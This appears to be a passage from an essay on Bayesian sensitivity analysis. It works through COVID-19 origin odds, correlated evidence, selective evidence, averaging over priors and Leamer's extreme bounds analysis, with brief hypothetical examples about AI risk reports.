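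Allowing for human error can change the numbers greatly. During the debate, Wilf mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 for a leak without this allowance, compared with 530 to 1 in the table. Wilf complained that the judges had compared Rootclaim's cautious figures with Miller's unadjusted ones. But Alexander warns that people can also be too humble. If you list 100 ways the sun might fail to rise tomorrow and give each a 1% chance to be safe, you will conclude that it has only a 37% chance of rising.

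A likelihood may also contain its own prior. Weissman gets 1 in 6, or $1/(4+2)$, for the furin cleavage site by starting from a uniform prior and counting four natural spillovers of related viruses into other animals, none of which produced a site. A prior with the same mean but half the weight gives $0.5/(4+1)$, or 1 in 10, which would raise the likelihood ratio from 3 to 5. Weissman keeps the uniform prior fixed when varying the prior for a leak.

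Weissman's treatment of another genetic clue shows how much can depend on background knowledge. Certain enzymes would cut the virus's genome into six pieces of a convenient size for laboratory work, as the DEFUSE drafts had planned. Only about 0.3% of natural coronaviruses have this pattern. If a laboratory would have produced it 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 33. But the virus closely resembles natural relatives around the cutting sites, and simulated evolution from those relatives produces the pattern about 20% of the time. If a laboratory started from such a virus and had a 50% chance of making any small change needed to complete the pattern, the ratio is only

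$$\frac{0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.5}{0.20} = 3$$

Weissman uses this lower figure. For a critic who thinks no laboratory would have bothered with the change, the ratio is 1 and the pattern isn't evidence.

### Ten pieces of evidence that amount to three

Suppose a report on AI risk lists ten findings, each 1.5 times as probable if catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. If the findings are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. But several may describe the same behavior in different tests, or come from models trained on much the same data. If the ten findings amount to three independent ones, the combined ratio is $1.5^3$, or about 3.4.

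| Prior | Posterior if all ten are independent | Posterior if they amount to three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 87% | 27% |

A reader with a prior of 1% should end up at 37% if the findings are independent, but at 3.3% if they amount to only three independent findings. The assumption used may not appear in the report. If the findings do amount to three, even a prior of 10% gives only 27%. An author who shows every prior from 1% to 10% but treats the findings as independent would then publish a range of 37% to 87%, which doesn't overlap with the correct range of 3.3% to 27%.

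For two pieces of evidence, the correct calculation is

$$\frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{not } H)}$$

The second fraction measures what $E_2$ adds for someone who already knows $E_1$. If $E_2$ adds nothing, the fraction is 1. Levin sets up the four ratios for COVID-19 this way, for example by asking how probable an outbreak in Wuhan was, given an outbreak in China. Weissman notes that SARS jumped to people several times whereas the COVID-19 virus has only one known spillover, but leaves this out because it overlaps with the failure to find an infected animal.

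Miller's extreme odds treat related events as independent. They include a 1 in 1,000 chance that the Wuhan laboratory had a suitable unpublished virus, a 1 in 10 chance that researchers there found it interesting enough to modify, and a 1 in 100 chance that they built the tools to do so, which multiply to one in a million. But a laboratory that kept such a virus for its experiments would probably also find it interesting and build the tools, in which case all three together are not much less likely than the first alone. Similarly, Alexander argues that researchers who would make one odd choice in designing the furin cleavage site might well make another.

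The same problem arises with the assumption that safety tests are independent, which Salako and Zhao question, and with the common assumption in AI risk models that inputs are independent. Varying the prior does not reveal the problem in either case.

### Choosing the evidence

Every virus has many features, and some will look suspicious by chance. Suppose an analyst checks 50 independent features, each with a 1 in 50 chance of matching a laboratory's plans by coincidence. The chance of at least one match is

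$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

The analyst would have reported a match in any of the 50 features, so the evidence is that at least one matched. Its likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6. The ratio appears to be 50 if the analyst reports only the match and assumes a leak would certainly have produced it.

*On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning, as applied to the origins of COVID-19* criticizes arguments for a lab leak that rely on coincidences. Alexander agrees that such arguments can mislead but thinks the furin cleavage site is an exception, because people were discussing a leak before anyone noticed the site.

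The final odds can depend heavily on which evidence an analysis leaves out. Weissman's main table omits the cluster of cases at the market. In an appendix, Weissman argues that the cluster is poor evidence for a natural origin because the virus was probably spreading before it reached the market and none of the 457 animal samples from there tested positive. (According to Alexander, nobody tested any raccoon dogs there, and they are a leading suspect.) Weissman's final odds are 1,100 to 1 for a leak. Adding Alexander's likelihood ratio of 1/500 for the first cases at the market would reduce them to about 2 to 1. The comparison is rough because Weissman's hypothesis of a natural origin includes many routes that don't involve the market. Weissman also leaves out evidence that would favor a leak, such as the Wuhan institute taking its virus database offline, because its weight is too subjective.

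### Averaging over a spread of priors

Weissman's paper, from October 2026, uses the language of robust Bayesian analysis. Weissman estimates the prior odds at 7 to 1 against a leak, but thinks this could be wrong by a factor of about ten in either direction. The likelihood ratios are 80 for the outbreak starting in Wuhan, 3.5 for the failure to find an infected animal, and 3 each for the virus's early adaptation to humans, the furin cleavage site and the pattern of cutting sites. Multiplying the prior odds by these ratios gives about 1,100 to 1 in favor of a leak.

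To allow for uncertainty about the prior, Weissman gives the logarithm of the prior odds a heavy-tailed distribution (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of $\ln 10$). Weissman then averages the posterior probability over this distribution and converts the average back to odds, which gives 85 to 1. This raises the probability of a natural origin from about 0.1% to 1.2%.

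About half of that 1.2% comes from prior odds below roughly 1 to 7,500, which have less than 1% of the total weight, so the answer depends on how far the tail extends. A commenter on Weissman's blog tested this on an earlier version of the analysis, where the odds were about 66,000 to 1 before averaging and 460 to 1 afterwards. The commenter considered prior odds below 1 to 100,000 unjustifiable, and making that the lower limit raised the averaged odds to 4,000 to 1. With a normal distribution, which has much thinner tails, the limit had little effect.

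The order of the steps matters even more. As in the earlier example with four priors, averaging the posteriors ignores what the evidence implies about the priors. The average prior in Weissman's distribution is about 21%. Updating that on the same evidence gives odds of about 2,000 to 1, higher than the original 1,100 to 1. So if uncertainty about the prior were the only problem, a single Bayesian analyst should become slightly more confident of a leak.

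Weissman's method makes more sense as a way to combine the opinions of many people who won't change how much weight they give one another. Weissman also told the commenter that the wide spread is partly meant to allow for major errors in the likelihoods. That is a good reason for caution, but it means readers can't tell how much of the reduction from 1,100 to 85 is due to the prior.

### Extreme bounds analysis

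In the 1980s, economists had a similar argument about what a sensitivity analysis should cover. Edward Leamer had noticed that researchers often ran many regressions and published the one they liked. A regression estimates the effect of one variable while holding others constant, so the estimate can depend on which others the researcher includes. In extreme bounds analysis, Leamer separated the variables that had to be included from "doubtful" ones, which the researcher might leave out or combine. The analysis gives the highest and lowest estimates for any treatment of the doubtful variables. In Bayesian terms, it allows every prior for their effects that is centered on zero.

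In 1983, Leamer used the method to study whether executions deter murder in the United States. Leamer imagined several researchers with different views about which variables were doubtful. For a "right winger", estimates ranged from 1 to 23 murders prevented per execution. For a "bleeding heart", they ranged from 26 murders prevented to 12 caused. Leamer concluded that the evidence was too fragile to believe.

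Michael McAleer, Adrian Pagan and Paul Volker objected in 1985 that the bounds depend on which variables the researcher calls doubtful. A researcher can make a result look fragile by putting an important variable on the doubtful list, or robust by taking variables off it. Leamer's imaginary researchers illustrate this, but a reader who sees only one of their ranges cannot tell what the others would have found.

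Bounds can also be too strict. In 1992 Ross Levine and David Renelt applied a version of the method to economic growth and found that almost nothing was robustly related to it. Xavier Sala-i-Martin replied in 1997 that if you run enough regressions, a variable's estimated effect will almost always change sign in at least one. He looked at the whole distribution of estimates instead and found many variables that seemed to matter. This approach requires weighting the regressions, and people can disagree about the weights too.

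### What learning doesn't remove

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare the effects of small errors in different parts of a Bayesian model. A decision-maker has a posterior for an unknown quantity $\theta$ and a likelihood for each possible outcome given $\theta$. They want to know how much the expected cost of a decision could rise if either is slightly wrong. For a common way of measuring such errors, and apart from a constant,

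- posterior sensitivity is the standard deviation, across values of $\theta$, of the expected cost
- likelihood sensitivity is the average, across values of $\theta$, of the standard deviation of the cost

Suppose a machine breaks down on an unknown share of days, and each breakdown causes a loss of 1 unit. The posterior sensitivity is then the standard deviation of the posterior, which is about 0.03 after 100 days with 10 breakdowns and 0.003 after 10,000 days with 1,000 breakdowns. The likelihood sensitivity is about 0.3 in both cases, because even someone who knows that the machine breaks down on 10% of days can't predict which days, and the model of those days may be wrong. In general, learning removes the posterior sensitivity and the influence of the prior, but the likelihood sensitivity usually remains.

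These formulas test the likelihood for the next outcome while holding the posterior fixed, so they leave out the error that a wrong likelihood has already caused in the posterior. Owhadi and colleagues' brittleness results show how large that error can be in the worst case.

### Remedies and their cost

The most direct remedy is to give a range to each likelihood ratio as well as to the prior. In the example with ten findings, suppose each ratio is between 1 and 2.25 instead of exactly 1.5. The combined ratio is then between 1 and about 3,300, and a reader with a prior of 1% could end up anywhere from 1% to 97%. Few decisions are robust over such a range. Drawing the ten ratios independently at random would narrow it, but only by assuming that their errors cancel out, as in the simulation of losing control.

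An author can keep the result usable by asking how wrong the likelihood ratios would have to be to change the conclusion. If each of Weissman's five ratios were four times too high, the odds of a leak would fall from 1,100 to 1 to about even. Readers can then judge whether errors of that size are plausible, as they do with a break-even prior. Starting from even prior odds, Levin's four ratios would each have to be off by a factor of about 11 to bring the final odds back to even.

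When people dispute the list of hypotheses or the evidence, a paper can include a separate table for each rival model. For COVID-19, it could cover all natural origins or the market alone, each with and without the disputed evidence, for a total of four tables. Every further yes-or-no choice doubles the number. As with Leamer's doubtful variables, someone has to decide which choices to include.

Independent teams can find choices that an author made without realizing it. Alexander suggested that Wilf train five people in Rootclaim's method and see whether they reach similar answers working separately. Wilf doubted that this would convince many people but had no better idea. Agreement would show that the method is reliable, although people with the same teacher could all make the same mistake.

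Finding out why teams disagree also takes a lot of work. A 2025 WHO report called a natural origin the best-supported hypothesis for covid while leaving the question open, and Weissman had found strong odds for a leak. Gelman (2025), in *Controversy over different estimates of covid origins probabilities*, thinks a qualified person could reconcile the two but isn't sure anyone would want to. Gelman had helped reconcile conflicting evaluations of a development project in Africa, and other researchers had cited the resulting paper only twice in three years.

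Analysts can also fix the evidence and the ranges in advance, which stops them from picking out coincidences or adjusting a range after seeing the result. Weissman describes another team's study of COVID-19 that also favored a leak, using a mostly pre-specified list of features from a tool for telling deliberate releases of a pathogen from natural outbreaks. However, the tool gives a score that doesn't translate naturally into odds, and a fixed list can miss whatever is unusual about a new case. Fixing the evidence and ranges in advance suits planned tests of AI systems better than an event that has already happened.

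Sometimes governments can make a decision without knowing how an outbreak began. A commenter on Gelman's second post argued that, while the origin is uncertain, governments should adopt policies that protect against every plausible cause. Alexander thinks a leak is unlikely but still wants people to learn the lessons of both origin stories. Governments can regulate risky virus research and close markets that sell live wild animals. If they can do only one of these, the disputed likelihood ratios matter again.
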